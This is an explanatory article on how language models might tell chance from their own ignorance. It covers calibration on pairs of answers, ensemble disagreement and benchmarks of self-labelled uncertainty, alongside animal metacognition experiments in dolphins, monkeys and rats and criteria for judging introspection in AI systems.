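This difference is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 for the fair coin and 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25 for the digit. Its square root is the typical distance between the model's 50% and the right probability. That distance is 0 for the fair coin, 0.3 for the coin with an unknown bias and 0.5 for the digit.

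Ordinary log-loss now rewards the model for making the distinction. Its loss is 1.39 if it gives each of the four pairs of answers about the digit 25%, but 0.69 if it gives the two matching pairs 50% each. The argument about q no longer applies, because the chance of a matching pair depends on the spread of the possible probabilities as well as their average.

Johnson and colleagues compare a model that sees one answer before predicting a second to a student who copies from a neighbour. A student who knows the answer gains nothing by looking, so the amount by which the first answer improves the model's prediction of the second measures what the model didn't know. They prove that a model is calibrated about pairs if and only if its average prediction and its covariance are both correct for each group of questions it can't tell apart.

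They also divide the probability the model gives an answer by the probability it gives that answer after seeing it once. This ratio is 1 for the fair coin and 0.5 for the digit. It is 1/365 for a birthday if the model gives each of 365 dates equal probability. If the model is calibrated about pairs of answers, one minus the average ratio is an upper limit on how often it gives answers that no informed person would give.

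Johnson and colleagues tested the method on small photographs, each labelled by more than 50 people. The model predicted what share of people chose each label. They compared the model's estimate of its own squared error with the actual error. They did the same for eight separately trained networks, using the disagreement among the networks as the estimate.

| Method | Estimated error | Actual error | Estimated error, harder images | Actual error, harder images |
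|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on pairs | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |

When the researchers scrambled the centre of each image and added more labels, the eight networks' error almost tripled, but their predictions differed from one another no more than before. The model trained on pairs detected most of the increase in error.

Another experiment trained a small language model, with 19 million parameters, to make true statements about digits of π, such as "That's an even number". Early digits appeared in the training data more often than late ones. The model hadn't learned digit 2,506, and its ratio for "That's an even number" was 0.53, close to the ideal value of one half. Across 3,000 digits, the share of false statements was usually slightly below the limit the theory predicts. However, the ratio occasionally rose above 1, which is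 impossible for a calibrated model, and on some malformed answers it reached 10,000 or more.

Two answers show only the average and spread of the possible probabilities. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues extend the method to larger sets of answers, which show more of the distribution. *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (2026) explains how to use pairs of answers to correct the uncertainty estimates of an already trained model.

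### Whether ordinary text already contains pairs

Language models train on documents, not on single answers to isolated questions. A long document often mentions a fact several times, and the model predicts each mention from the ones before it. If an article about π gives the 2,506th digit twice, log-loss rewards the model for being unsure the first time and nearly certain the second, as it does with the pairs.

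*Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts* (Ye and Namkoong, 2024) gives this idea a theoretical basis for sequences whose order doesn't matter, such as repeated tosses of one coin. A model that predicts such tosses well must revise its predictions when earlier tosses give evidence about the coin. With the 80% or 20% coin, one head should raise the model's probability of another head from 50% to 68%, whereas with a fair coin it should stay at 50%. The model's ignorance about the coin therefore shows up as variation in the sequences it predicts, although nobody trained it to report a distribution over probabilities.

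The results of Bengs and colleagues therefore don't settle whether a language model can tell chance from its own ignorance, since they apply to losses that score one answer at a time. But many facts appear only once in the training text and so provide no pairs. Even a birthday that appears in five documents provides none if each document gives it once and the model reads them separately. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues point out that some outcomes, such as the course of a patient's illness, happen only once by nature, a limit they call inherent to the task.

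A model might make up for the lack of repetition by generalizing. It doesn't have to see Adam Kalai's birthday twice if it has learned from other people's biographies that birthdays don't change. It could then treat any spread in its probabilities over dates as ignorance. Recognizing the type of question may be enough when the question plainly has one fixed answer, but it isn't when chance and ignorance are mixed, as with the coin of unknown bias.

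A more serious difficulty is that repeated mentions are rarely independent. If a news story reports that a coin landed heads, a second mention two paragraphs later will also be heads. Both sentences describe one toss, so the coin produces matching pairs just as the digit does. A writer who gets a birthday wrong will also tend to repeat the mistake. Text does contain some independent answers, such as records of repeated experiments and forum threads in which several people answer one question, but a model has to learn to distinguish these from one author's repeated claims. It might also repeat an answer from its prompt only because it has learned to copy, which would make it look ignorant of something it knew.

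Some direct evidence indicates that language models represent the difference between chance and their own ignorance. In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) compared a small model with a much larger one, which they used as a stand-in for the truth. If the small model was unsure of the next token and the large one was confident, they counted the small model's uncertainty as ignorance. Simple probes of the small model's internal states accurately predicted where the large model would be more confident, and probes trained on one kind of text also worked on others. However, the large model has gaps in its own knowledge, which the experiment would count as chance. The probes also learned from the large model's behaviour, so their success shows that the small model contains the information but doesn't show that it uses it.

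### Disagreement between models

The most common way to estimate ignorance is to train several models, known as an ensemble, and measure how much they disagree. If they all assign a claim a 50% probability, the method attributes the uncertainty to chance. If half of them assign it 90% and the rest 10%, the method attributes most of the uncertainty to ignorance. But if none of the models has learned whether a particular digit of π is even, they may all assign 50%, and the method will then attribute the uncertainty to chance even though the digit is fixed.

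*Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) shows that errors shared by a whole ensemble make its estimate of chance too high and its estimate of ignorance too low. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how this changes as language models grow. They divided ignorance into a visible part, which an ensemble removes when it pools its members' predictions, and an invisible part that remains. Both shrink in larger models, but the invisible part shrinks faster. Their estimates for pairs of Qwen models imply that making the models ten times larger reduces the visible part by about 24% and the invisible part by about 47%. Disagreement among an ensemble's members therefore reflects a larger share of their ignorance when the models are larger. The exact share is uncertain because nobody knows how predictable text ultimately is.

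Training many large models is also expensive. *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation* (2026) proposes using small draft models to estimate a large model's ignorance. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (2025) describes using one model and varying how it interprets the question. Disagreement between the answers then counts as ambiguity in the question rather than ignorance, and any uncertainty that remains under a single interpretation counts as ignorance.

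The line between chance and ignorance also depends partly on what one takes as given. How a coin landed under a cup is a fixed fact to anyone who can lift the cup and a matter of chance to everyone else. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) similarly counts disagreement among the models in an ensemble as ignorance if someone will choose one of them to use, but not if they will always use the pooled prediction.

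### Asking models which kind of uncertainty they have

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, tested whether language models can identify why they can't answer a question. Their categories differ somewhat from chance and ignorance. "Data uncertain" means the question is ambiguous, lacks necessary information or has no objective answer. "Model uncertain" means the question has one answer but the model can't find it unaided. Models had to reason step by step about each of more than 3,500 questions from six datasets, then give an answer or one of these labels.

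The unanswerable questions included mathematics problems with a missing condition and questions such as what people born deaf hear when they think. The answerable questions were hard and included olympiad mathematics and questions that normally require a web search. "Model uncertain" was the correct label for any answerable question that the model being tested failed to answer correctly.

They scored each label with F1, which combines the share of relevant questions that received the label with the share of its uses that were correct. These are the results, in percent, for some of the 18 models:

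| Model | Knowledge: data uncertain | Knowledge: model uncertain | Reasoning: data uncertain | Reasoning: model uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.2 | 66.6 | 82.3 | 80.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.2 | 67.4 | 82.5 | 86.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.0 | 29.0 | 57.6 | 70.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 69.8 | 48.9 | 60.2 | 89.5 |
| Qwen3-235B, standard | 73.2 | 53.2 | 70.4 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 67.9 | 40.5 | 68.1 | 0.0 |

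Ren and colleagues conclude that models recognize flawed questions fairly well but are much worse at recognizing their own limits. The first result is less impressive than it looks, because scores around 70 on the "data uncertain" label are only slightly better than the 66.7 a model would get by giving every question that label. A model that never answered and chose between the two labels at random would score 50 on both.

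A low score for "model uncertain" can also have more than one cause. Suppose there are some answerable questions that a model fails to answer correctly. It gives wrong answers to 80% of them and correctly labels the other 20% "model uncertain". Even if it never misuses the label, it scores only 33. The model may be able to tell its own limits from flaws in the question but be too reluctant to abstain.

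The researchers did find clear cases of confusion between the two. One precise question was which joke someone removed from the Wikipedia page for "Dragon" on a leap day before 2008. Models that couldn't answer it often labeled it vague or unverifiable. Models also made the opposite mistake. When a problem about two chocolate makers left out a necessary quantity, they often introduced a symbol for it and then attributed the difficulty to their own inability to work out its value.

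The thinking version of Qwen3-235B, which reasons at length before it answers, was slightly more accurate on the reasoning tasks than the standard version (80.0% against 78.9%), but its score for recognizing its own limits was zero, against 84.8 for the standard version. Ren and colleagues suggest that training for reasoning leads models to treat every problem as one they can solve, so they attribute their failures to the question. All five Qwen models were worse at recognizing their limits on reasoning tasks when they used thinking. But three of the five were better at it on knowledge tasks, and GPT-5 mini, which also uses thinking, had the best score of any model on reasoning tasks. All these models date from 2024 and 2025, so the results may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

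The spread of a model's answers wouldn't reliably replace the model's own explanation of its uncertainty. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports that Gemma-3-12b-Instruct often settles on one reading of an ambiguous question and answers it consistently, so its measured uncertainty is lower than for questions it gets wrong. When a question has several correct answers, measured uncertainty rises even though the model is right. For some models, uncertainty stated in words detected ambiguity better than measured uncertainty did.

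Ren and colleagues also trained two small Qwen models to use the labels, with 5,000 examples based on mathematics problems. Some problems were ordinary, some were too hard for the models and some lacked a necessary condition. A right answer or the correct label scored 1, replying "model uncertain" instead of giving the right answer scored 0, and anything else scored −1. The 4-billion-parameter model's score for recognizing its own limits rose from 23.3 to 53.5 on reasoning tasks and from 7.6 to 20.7 on knowledge tasks, with no loss of accuracy. The 8-billion-parameter model, which used thinking, improved from 18.7 to 60.8 on reasoning tasks and from 35.6 to 54.1 on knowledge tasks.

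The gains on knowledge tasks suggest that the models learned something that applies beyond mathematics. But the flawed questions and the hard ones came from different datasets, so a model could do fairly well by learning what each kind of question looks like. The test also assumes that every failure has a single cause, but a problem may lack a necessary condition and the model may also be too weak at mathematics to notice.

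## Animals that decline tests: self-knowledge or learned cues

Ren and colleagues could ask language models to label the reason they had no answer. Animals can't do this, so psychologists give them a difficult test and a way to decline it. An animal that mostly declines the tests it would have failed seems to know something about the limits of its knowledge. But it might only have learned that certain sounds or pictures rarely lead to food, which wouldn't require self-knowledge.

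### A dolphin with a third paddle

In 1995, J. David Smith and colleagues published the first experiment of this kind, on a bottlenose dolphin called Natua. On half of the trials he heard a 2,100 Hz tone and had to touch one paddle. On the other half he heard a lower tone, between 1,200 and 2,099 Hz, and had to touch a second paddle. A third paddle let him skip the trial, which earned him no food but made the next tone an easy one.

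*The Cognitive Architecture of Uncertainty* (Smith, Jackson and Church, 2019) reports that the dolphin Natua's threshold for telling low tones from the high one was about 2,080 Hz, and that he used the third paddle, which let him decline a trial, most at about 2,085 Hz. On difficult trials he also swam slowly, waggled his head or worked his jaw. Observers who didn't know the pitch rated this behavior, and his hesitation rose and fell with pitch much as his use of the third paddle did. People who took a similar test behaved almost identically, and people in such tests say they decline because they feel unsure.

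Smith and colleagues argue that Natua can't have treated the hard tones as a third kind of sound with its own response. A tone of 2,085 Hz is only about an eighth of a semitone below 2,100 Hz, and successive tones came about a minute apart. They compare him to someone in the shower who wonders whether the phone is ringing but doesn't hear a third sound halfway between ringing and silence.

Hampton (2009), in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans*, accepts that Natua showed metacognition in a broad sense, since he adjusted his behavior to his own chances of success. But Hampton lists four possible explanations:

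- Natua may have learned that tones in a certain range seldom led to food.
- He may have learned to touch the third paddle whenever he found himself hesitating.
- All three paddles were available at once, so he may have touched the third simply because neither of the others attracted him strongly.
- He may have detected his own uncertainty by introspection.

Hampton calls every explanation except introspection a public mechanism, because none of them requires information that only the animal has. Suppose a friend asks a psychologist whether she could answer a six-year-old's question about psychology. She can confidently say yes, but so could anyone who knows what her job is. If a colleague asks whether she remembers the title of B. F. Skinner's first book, she has to search her memory, and she can judge the result better than her colleague can.

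The dolphin experiment can't distinguish between the four explanations. Hampton suggests repeating it with new tones, for example 3,100 Hz against anything lower. If Natua had learned to avoid particular frequencies, he would have to learn which of the new ones to avoid. If he was responding to his own uncertainty, he should decline the hard tones immediately.

Memory tests can remove the cue in the sound or picture. In 1998, Smith and colleagues showed two macaques lists of four shapes, then asked whether a single shape had been on the list. Like people, the monkeys remembered the first and last shapes best, and they declined more often when the shape came from the middle, though nothing on the screen indicated its position in the list. However, one monkey, Baker, declined most often when the shape was new, even though he was very accurate on those trials. Hampton suggests that Baker may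 have been slow to reject new shapes and used his own slowness as the cue, but checking this would require the response times.

### Choosing before the test appears

In 2001, Hampton published an experiment that removed more of these cues. A macaque saw a picture and, after a delay, chose whether to take a memory test that it couldn't yet see. If it took the test, it had to find the picture among several others. It got a favorite food for a right answer, nothing for a wrong answer, and always a less attractive food for declining. On some trials the monkey had to take the test.

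These compulsory tests show whether a monkey declines the tests whose answers it has forgotten. Suppose a monkey chooses from four pictures, remembers the right one 60% of the time and otherwise guesses. It gets 70% of compulsory tests right, because one guess in four succeeds. If it declines whenever it has forgotten, it gets every test it accepts right. If it declines at random, it still gets 70% of the tests it accepts right.

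Hampton's monkeys were more accurate on tests they had chosen to take. They declined more often after long delays, and they declined the great majority of tests when Hampton had shown them no picture at all. The pictures changed every day, so the monkeys couldn't have learned to avoid particular ones. They also chose before the test pictures appeared, so they couldn't have used their own hesitation between those pictures as a cue. Having ruled out these cues, Hampton tentatively favors introspection. Another possibility is that the monkeys noticed they were inattentive, from their posture for example, but this would explain the trials without a picture only if seeing a picture was what made them attentive.

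In *Metacognition in the Rat*, Foote and Crystal (2007) adapted this design. A rat heard a noise lasting between 2 and 8 seconds, then poked its nose into one of two holes to take or decline a test. In the test, it pressed one lever if the noise had been short (up to 3.62 seconds) and another if it had been long (at least 4.42 seconds). A right answer earned six food pellets, a wrong answer earned none, and declining earned three. The three rats whose results Foote and Crystal report declined more often when the noise was close to the dividing line between short and long. Their accuracy on these noises also fell further when they had to take the test than when they could decline it.

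A rat that guessed would earn three pellets on average, the same as by declining, so declining could raise its average only if its accuracy was below 50%. The rats may have preferred three certain pellets to a gamble between six and none. How often an animal declines therefore depends partly on its attitude to risk, not just on what it knows about itself.

The rats could also have learned to avoid noises of medium length, since Foote and Crystal didn't test them on new sounds. Pigeons have done less well than rats or monkeys, and didn't reliably decline the right tests in the experiments that Hampton reviewed.

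### Bets, hints and hidden food

Kornell, Son and Terrace (2007), in *Transfer of Metacognitive Skills and Hint Seeking in Monkeys*, had macaques bet tokens, which they could exchange for food, on their answers. In one test, a monkey saw six pictures in turn and then had to find one of them among nine. Before learning whether it was right, it chose between two symbols, one for a high bet and one for a low bet. The high bet gained three tokens if the answer was right and lost three if it was wrong, while the low bet always gained one. The high bet therefore gains more on average than the low bet only if the chance of being right is above two in three. The monkeys bet high more often after right answers than after wrong ones.

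The monkeys had learned to bet in tests of perception, and they continued to bet well in this memory test. Learning only which perceptual stimuli were risky would not have helped them bet on their memory of new pictures. In another experiment, the monkeys learned to touch pictures in a fixed order and could request a hint, but they then received a less attractive reward. They requested fewer hints as they learned the order. This is weaker evidence than the betting, because a monkey that knows which picture comes next may simply touch it before doing anything else.

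An animal that bets after answering could also use its own response speed as a cue. Kornell and colleagues' monkeys took longer over wrong answers and tended to bet low after slow ones, so they could have relied on speed. This cue would also work in a new task. *Metacognition in monkeys during an oculomotor task* reports on two monkeys that responded to lights with eye movements and then bet on their decisions. Neither visible cues nor reaction times explained their bets.

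*Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection in monkeys* measured monkeys' confidence by how long they would wait for a reward. It then calculated their metacognitive efficiency, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones relative to how well the animal does the task, corrected for a general tendency to be confident. All four monkeys scored above zero in both perception and memory.

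Other researchers have let animals look for missing information. Josep Call and Malinda Carpenter hid food in one of several opaque tubes, sometimes while a child, chimpanzee or orangutan watched and sometimes out of view. The subject could look down the tubes before choosing one. Subjects tended to look when they hadn't seen where the food went, and to choose immediately when they had. Hampton and colleagues later found the same pattern in macaques, but the results for capuchin monkeys were less clear.

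*Spontaneous Metacognition in Rhesus Monkeys* describes a simpler test, in which each of 120 macaques made a single decision. Monkeys that saw a person apparently hide food tended to search the right place, while those whose view was blocked tended to peer into a spot from which they could check both hiding places. Because each monkey made only one decision, they couldn't have learned to do this during the experiment, but they might already have had a general habit of looking around when they haven't seen any food.

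### A confidence signal in rat neurons

In *Neural correlates, computation and behavioural impact of decision confidence*, Kepecs, Uchida and colleagues (2008) looked for neural signals of confidence in rats. They trained the rats to classify mixtures of two odors by which odor was stronger, so mixtures close to half and half were the hardest. They then compared the activity of individual neurons with models of how a brain might compute confidence.

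In one simple model, a rat's confidence is the distance between the mixture it perceives and the 50% boundary. Suppose its perception of the stronger odor's share has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The model then gives these results:

| True share of the stronger odor | Right answers | Average distance when right | Average distance when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
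| 52% | 58% | 8.8 | 7.3 |
| 60% | 84% | 12.9 | 5.3 |
| 70% | 98% | 20.6 | 3.7 |

As the mixtures get easier, the rat becomes more confident in its right answers but less confident in its wrong ones. It gets a 70% mixture wrong only if it misperceives the mixture by more than 20 points, and its perception then usually falls just on the wrong side of the 50% boundary. A rat that had only learned how often each mixture led to a reward would have the same expectation for a given mixture whether its answer was right or wrong.

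Kepecs and colleagues found that the firing of many neurons in rats' orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, closely matched the predictions of confidence models. When the researchers delayed the reward, the rats also waited longer if the models predicted higher confidence. They concluded that a brain can estimate confidence with fairly simple operations, without conscious awareness.

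Researchers later inactivated the orbitofrontal cortex in rats that expressed confidence by waiting. This disrupted the link between waiting and confidence but left the accuracy of the rats' decisions unchanged. The signal that guides waiting therefore seems at least partly separate from the process that produces the answer.

However, learned payoffs could explain the pattern in the table if the rat associated them with its *impressions* of the mixtures. When it badly misperceives a 70% mixture, the mixture seems close to half and half, and such impressions have often led to no reward.

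### How much a simple learner can do

Suppose an animal hears tones at six pitch levels, all equally often, and has to classify levels 1 to 3 as low and 4 to 6 as high. It hears the true level 40% of the time, one level too low 30% of the time and one level too high 30%. A right answer earns one unit of food. A wrong answer brings a delay that is as bad for the animal as losing three units. Declining brings neither food nor a delay. For each level it seems to hear, the animal learns only the average payoff of each answer.

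A tone that seems to be at level 3 is really at level 2, 3 or 4, with probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%. "Low" is therefore right 70% of the time. As in the earlier example of a test that takes off three points for each error, an answer with a 70% chance of being right has an average payoff of −0.2, so declining is better. If the tone seems to be at level 2, it is really at level 1, 2 or 3, so "low" is always right and earns 1. By symmetry, the animal declines when a tone seems to be at level 3 or 4 and answers in every other case. Its behavior looks like this:

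| True level | Declined | Accuracy on compulsory tests | Accuracy on chosen tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 6 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 or 5 | 30% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 or 4 | 70% | 70% | 100% |

The animal mostly declines the middle tones, and having a choice improves its accuracy where the test is hardest. Researchers had taken these two results as the main signs of metacognition in Hampton's monkeys and in the rats, but this animal has learned only average payoffs.

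Le Pelley (2012), in *Metacognitive Monkeys or Associative Animals?*, shows that a simple reinforcement learning model can reproduce the way monkeys avoid difficult trials. Crystal (2019), in *Comparative Approaches to Metacognition*, notes that Le Pelley's approach also reproduces the main results of Hampton's 2001 experiment and of an experiment by Foote and Crystal. In the collection *Research on animal metacognition*, Jozefowiez, Staddon and Cerutti describe another model that uses familiar principles of learning and meets both of the usual criteria in most tasks.

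A good fit doesn't show that the animal works like the model, though. Smith, Zakrzewski and Church (2015), in *Formal models in animal-metacognition research*, fitted a model of learned payoffs to about 3,000 trials in which a macaque judged whether a box of dots was sparse or dense. The predicted response proportions differed from the monkey's by less than two percentage points on average. But they also describe a rival model in which the monkey monitors its uncertainty and declines whenever its impression falls between two limits. Both models have two adjustable numbers. In the example with six tones, the rule "decline if the tone seems to lie between levels 2 and 5" produces exactly the same choices as the learned payoffs.

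The two descriptions also have more in common than the debate suggests. An answer's average payoff depends only on its chance of being right, so an animal that has learned an average payoff of −0.2 has in effect recorded a 70% chance of being right. But it can't use that information outside these six tones. If it had to classify pictures, it would need to learn the payoffs again.

In 2008, the philosopher Peter Carruthers gave a different sceptical explanation, in which beliefs and desires come in degrees. An animal that hears a difficult tone may weakly believe that it is low and, almost as strongly, that it is high. It also wants food and wants to avoid a delay. These beliefs and desires are enough to make declining the most attractive option, although they are all about tones, food and delays rather than the animal's own beliefs. Similarly, a faint memory may have little influence on what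 an animal does even if the animal doesn't represent the memory as faint.

Carruthers's explanation doesn't require conditioned responses to particular stimuli. Carruthers and Ritchie wrote in 2012 that the monkey research as a whole "cannot be explained in low-level associationist terms". They rejected the simplest learning account but didn't accept that the monkeys were thinking about their own minds.

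### Which explanations survive

Researchers have designed experiments to exclude each of the simpler explanations. In monkeys, the results were as follows:

| Explanation | Test designed to exclude it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Certain sounds or pictures have paid badly | New pictures and new tasks | Monkeys still declined or bet appropriately |
| Declining is attractive because it earns food | No reward for declining | They still declined hard trials |
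| Feedback after each trial teaches them which stimuli to avoid | Feedback only after a block of trials | They still declined hard trials |
| They respond to their own hesitation over the test | A choice before the test appears | They still declined when memory was poor |
| Answering competes directly with declining | A choice before the test, or a bet after it | Their choices still matched their accuracy |

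Delaying feedback does not rule out learned cues. Suppose the animal in the six-tone example gets its results only after every fourth trial, as a single total. A wrong answer still makes the total four units lower than a right answer would have, whatever happened on the other three trials. If the animal credits the whole total to each of its four choices, it learns more slowly but ends up with the same preferences. Le Pelley's model reproduces the results of an experiment by Couchman and colleagues in which monkeys declined difficult trials without getting feedback after each one.

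Transfer to new tasks is harder to explain, because payoffs learned for tones don't apply to pictures. However, Smith and colleagues described another simple model in 2008, in which declining has the same moderate appeal on every trial because it has been rewarded in the past. The animal declines whenever every other response appeals to it less. If a new picture leaves only a faint memory, the tendency to respond is weak and the animal declines, even though it has learned no payoffs for that picture.

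Crystal says that this model predicts the behavior of Hampton's monkeys even on trials without a picture. Because of the model, he also concluded that his own results with rats don't require metacognition. He had planned to test whether rats would decline the right trials in new tasks, but he came to think that simple models undermined the case for metacognition.

Smith and colleagues reply that such models would fit even the behavior of a person who was consciously unsure. This is a good reason not to judge whether an animal has metacognition from its behavior alone, or from how closely such a model fits that behavior.

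Smith and colleagues think a better approach is to study how animals decide whether to decline a test. In one experiment, macaques judged whether a box was sparse or dense while holding something else in memory. The memory task made them decline less often but had little effect on their sparse and dense responses. Smith and colleagues take this to mean that declining requires more deliberate processing. A simple model could fit the result by making declining less appealing, but it wouldn't explain why a memory task should have that effect.

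Basile and colleagues, including Hampton, compared seven explanations in a 2015 study. Macaques could either take a memory test immediately or see the answer again first. The researchers found no support for six of the explanations:

- The monkeys used their own behavior, such as hesitation, as a cue.
- They had learned a fixed response by rote.
- They reacted to a mismatch between what they expected and what they saw.
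- The responses of taking the test and seeing the answer competed with each other.
- They followed a general strategy of searching for whatever was missing.
- They stored the answer in their posture, as an animal might by continuing to face the right door.

The remaining explanation was that the monkeys monitored their memory. They repeatedly chose to see the answer again when their memory was poor, whether it had faded naturally or the researchers had weakened it.

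Carruthers's explanation isn't among the six, and the results don't exclude it, because Carruthers also holds that a weak memory leads an animal to seek help. Hampton's 2001 design makes this explanation somewhat harder to defend. When the monkeys chose, they saw only symbols for taking and declining the test, and a faint memory of a picture doesn't by itself favor either symbol. The monkeys must have learned to use the strength of the memory to choose between them. Carruthers could answer that a faint memory simply weakens their expectation of getting food if they take the test.

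The remaining disagreement is mostly about what counts as self-knowledge. Hampton accepts that an animal has it if the animal's choice depends on a private signal of how good its memory is. Hampton (2019) concludes that some monkey metacognition appears to depend on introspection in this sense. Carruthers requires the animal to represent the memory as its own state. The experiments provide good evidence that macaques meet Hampton's standard, but they don't establish that any animal meets Carruthers's.

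### Recent work on monkeys, apes and rats

*Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, a review from late 2024, reports strong evidence that macaques can accurately monitor some of their memories. It finds no significant differences between great ape species in tests of information seeking, although gorillas sometimes respond slightly differently, possibly because they are more sensitive to effort or more confident. *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events* reports that macaques selectively declined difficult tests of which event had come first, so they can monitor their memory of order as well as whether they have seen a picture.

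In *Prospective and concurrent metamemory of familiarity and working memory by rhesus monkeys*, Nasrini, Dove-VanWormer and Hampton (2025) compare judgments that monkeys make before and during a test to find out which signals the animals use. A monkey actively keeps a picture in working memory, so that signal is available before the test, but a feeling of familiarity arises only when the picture appears again. Making an animal choose before the test therefore removes misleading cues, but it can also remove familiarity, which is a real memory signal.

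The evidence on rats is mixed. In *Rats adaptively seek information to accommodate a lack of information*, rats looked behind them much more often when a task required information from there than when it didn't. Iwasaki and Taniuchi (2023), in *Rats did not show evidence of prospective information-seeking*, gave rats a chance to look at a cue that would disappear before a test. Even after extensive training, the rats explored no more than when the cue would still be there during the test. The study used only four rats, so it is weak evidence that rats can't seek information in advance.

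### Criteria that apply to any system

In 2009, Crystal and Foote, in *Metacognition in animals*, complained that the field had no accepted standard for a convincing demonstration. Smith and Crystal still disagree about how much the experiments show. Even so, the controls that researchers now expect amount to a fairly clear set of criteria, and none of them requires the subject to be an animal. Ackerman (2026), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, for example, adapts opt-out tests for language models. A system has a good claim to monitor its own knowledge if it meets these conditions:

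1. It does a task on which an observer can score its success, and it sometimes fails.
2. It has a second response, such as declining, betting or seeking information, and uses it mainly when it would otherwise fail. The best test is to control what the system knows, as Hampton did by showing no picture.
3. It does better on tests it chooses to take than on comparable tests it has to take.
4. It uses the second response appropriately on new material and in new tasks, without further training.
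5. Publicly available information, such as how hard the question looks or how long the system takes, doesn't fully explain its choices.
6. Its monitoring can be separated from what it does with the result.

Hampton's minimum standard covers only the first two conditions. It requires a task on which success varies, a second response, and a measured correlation between success and that response. The third condition applies when the second response is to decline the test. A system that bets on every answer would instead have to bet more when it is right.

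The condition that monitoring be separated from its use comes from *Dolphins on the Witness Stand* (Goldsmith and Koriat, 2003), which argues that an animal that behaves *as if* it monitors its knowledge hasn't shown that it does. The paper suggests using hesitation like Natua's as a separate measure of confidence. In the six-tone example, reducing the penalty for a mistake from three units to one raises the expected score for an answer with a 70% chance of being right from −0.2 to 0.4, so the animal should stop declining. Its hesitation should stay the same, because its chance of being right hasn't changed.

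Suppose a machine sorts letters by handwritten postcode and passes some of them to a clerk. Its owners could make it sort every letter for a day to see whether the ones it normally passes on are the ones it would misread. If it passes on every smudged envelope, anyone who can see the smudges could predict its choices. But if it passes on letters when its two best readings are nearly tied, it is using a signal from its own processing. This signal should also help it with unfamiliar handwriting. If the clerk's time becomes more expensive, the machine should pass on fewer letters while scoring the readings as before. Such a machine could meet all six conditions, although few people would think it was conscious of being unsure.

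## Whether models read their own state or judge the question

When a language model declines to answer a question about Adam Kalai's birthday, it may be relying only on how obscure the question looks, which an outsider could also judge. Or it may be using something about its own state, such as how widely its probabilities spread over different dates. Psychologists designed controls to separate these explanations in animals. Such controls are even more important for language models, because their training data contains a lot of information about which questions people find hard.

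Privileged access is information that a system has about itself and that outsiders can't easily get. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people notice without observing their own behavior. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) counts a model as introspecting only if its way of learning about its internal state is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. A patient who checks for a fever by reading a thermometer isn't introspecting, because anyone else could read it too.

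### Ten models trained to predict their own accuracy

Yax and colleagues trained ten small open models to predict how well they would do on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic before answering them. The researchers kept whole topics out of the training, so a model trained on surgery and pediatrics, for example, was tested on ophthalmology. They defined a model's accuracy on a question as the probability it gave to the right option.

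Before training, the researchers asked the models to state in words how likely they were to be right. These statements were almost unrelated to accuracy, with an average correlation of 0.04. After training, the correlation was 0.73, but the researchers now measured confidence with a probe at the end of the network instead of asking the models to state it. The improvement therefore combines the effects of training and of the change in measurement.

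Yax and colleagues then asked what the trained confidence was tracking. One possibility was accuracy, and another was output consistency, which is how concentrated a model's probabilities are on one option, whether or not that option is right:

consistency = 1 − H(p) / log M

Here M is the number of options and H(p) = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ is the entropy of the model's probabilities, which is highest when they are all equal. Suppose a question has four options and A is the right one:

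| Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C and D | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 1% | 1% each | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 25% | 25% | 25% each | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1% | 97% | 1% each | 0.01 | 0.88 |

A model gives a firmly held wrong answer as consistently as a firmly held right one. If its confidence tracks that consistency, a graph of its confidence against its accuracy will be U-shaped, with high confidence where accuracy is lowest and where it is highest.

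The medical questions produced this curve. The confidence of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, was about right on questions it reliably got right, but far too high on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the rate for random guessing, although its accuracy on many questions was lower than that. Its confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81), whereas in arithmetic it correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

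Yax and colleagues suspected that the arithmetic test was too similar to the training. The test consisted of easy multiplication, and the models had been trained on easy addition and harder multiplication. They therefore tested every model on every set of questions. Models trained on arithmetic tracked accuracy only in arithmetic, and tracked consistency in science and medicine. Models trained on science or medicine tracked consistency on every set.

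The same pattern held for individual questions. The researchers measured how far each of 38,581 test questions was in meaning from its 100 nearest training questions. The greater the distance, the more closely confidence matched consistency rather than accuracy, though the correlation was only moderate (0.49).

Models learned to track consistency early in training. With more training on science or medicine, they came to predict their accuracy on the training questions almost perfectly, but they still tracked consistency on the held-out topics. They had apparently learned their own results on particular questions, which didn't help them with new subjects.

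### First-person and third-person metacognition

Yax and colleagues call consistency tracking a form of first-person metacognition, because the model reads a property of its own state. They compare accuracy tracking to third-person metacognition, and think the model learns which kinds of problem it gets right much as an observer could by watching it take many arithmetic tests.

The end of the network directly encodes the probabilities of the answers, so the probe might simply have picked up consistency from there. To check, the researchers retrained the models with the probe in the middle of the network. Confidence still tracked consistency in science and medicine, but in arithmetic it no longer tracked accuracy much better than consistency.

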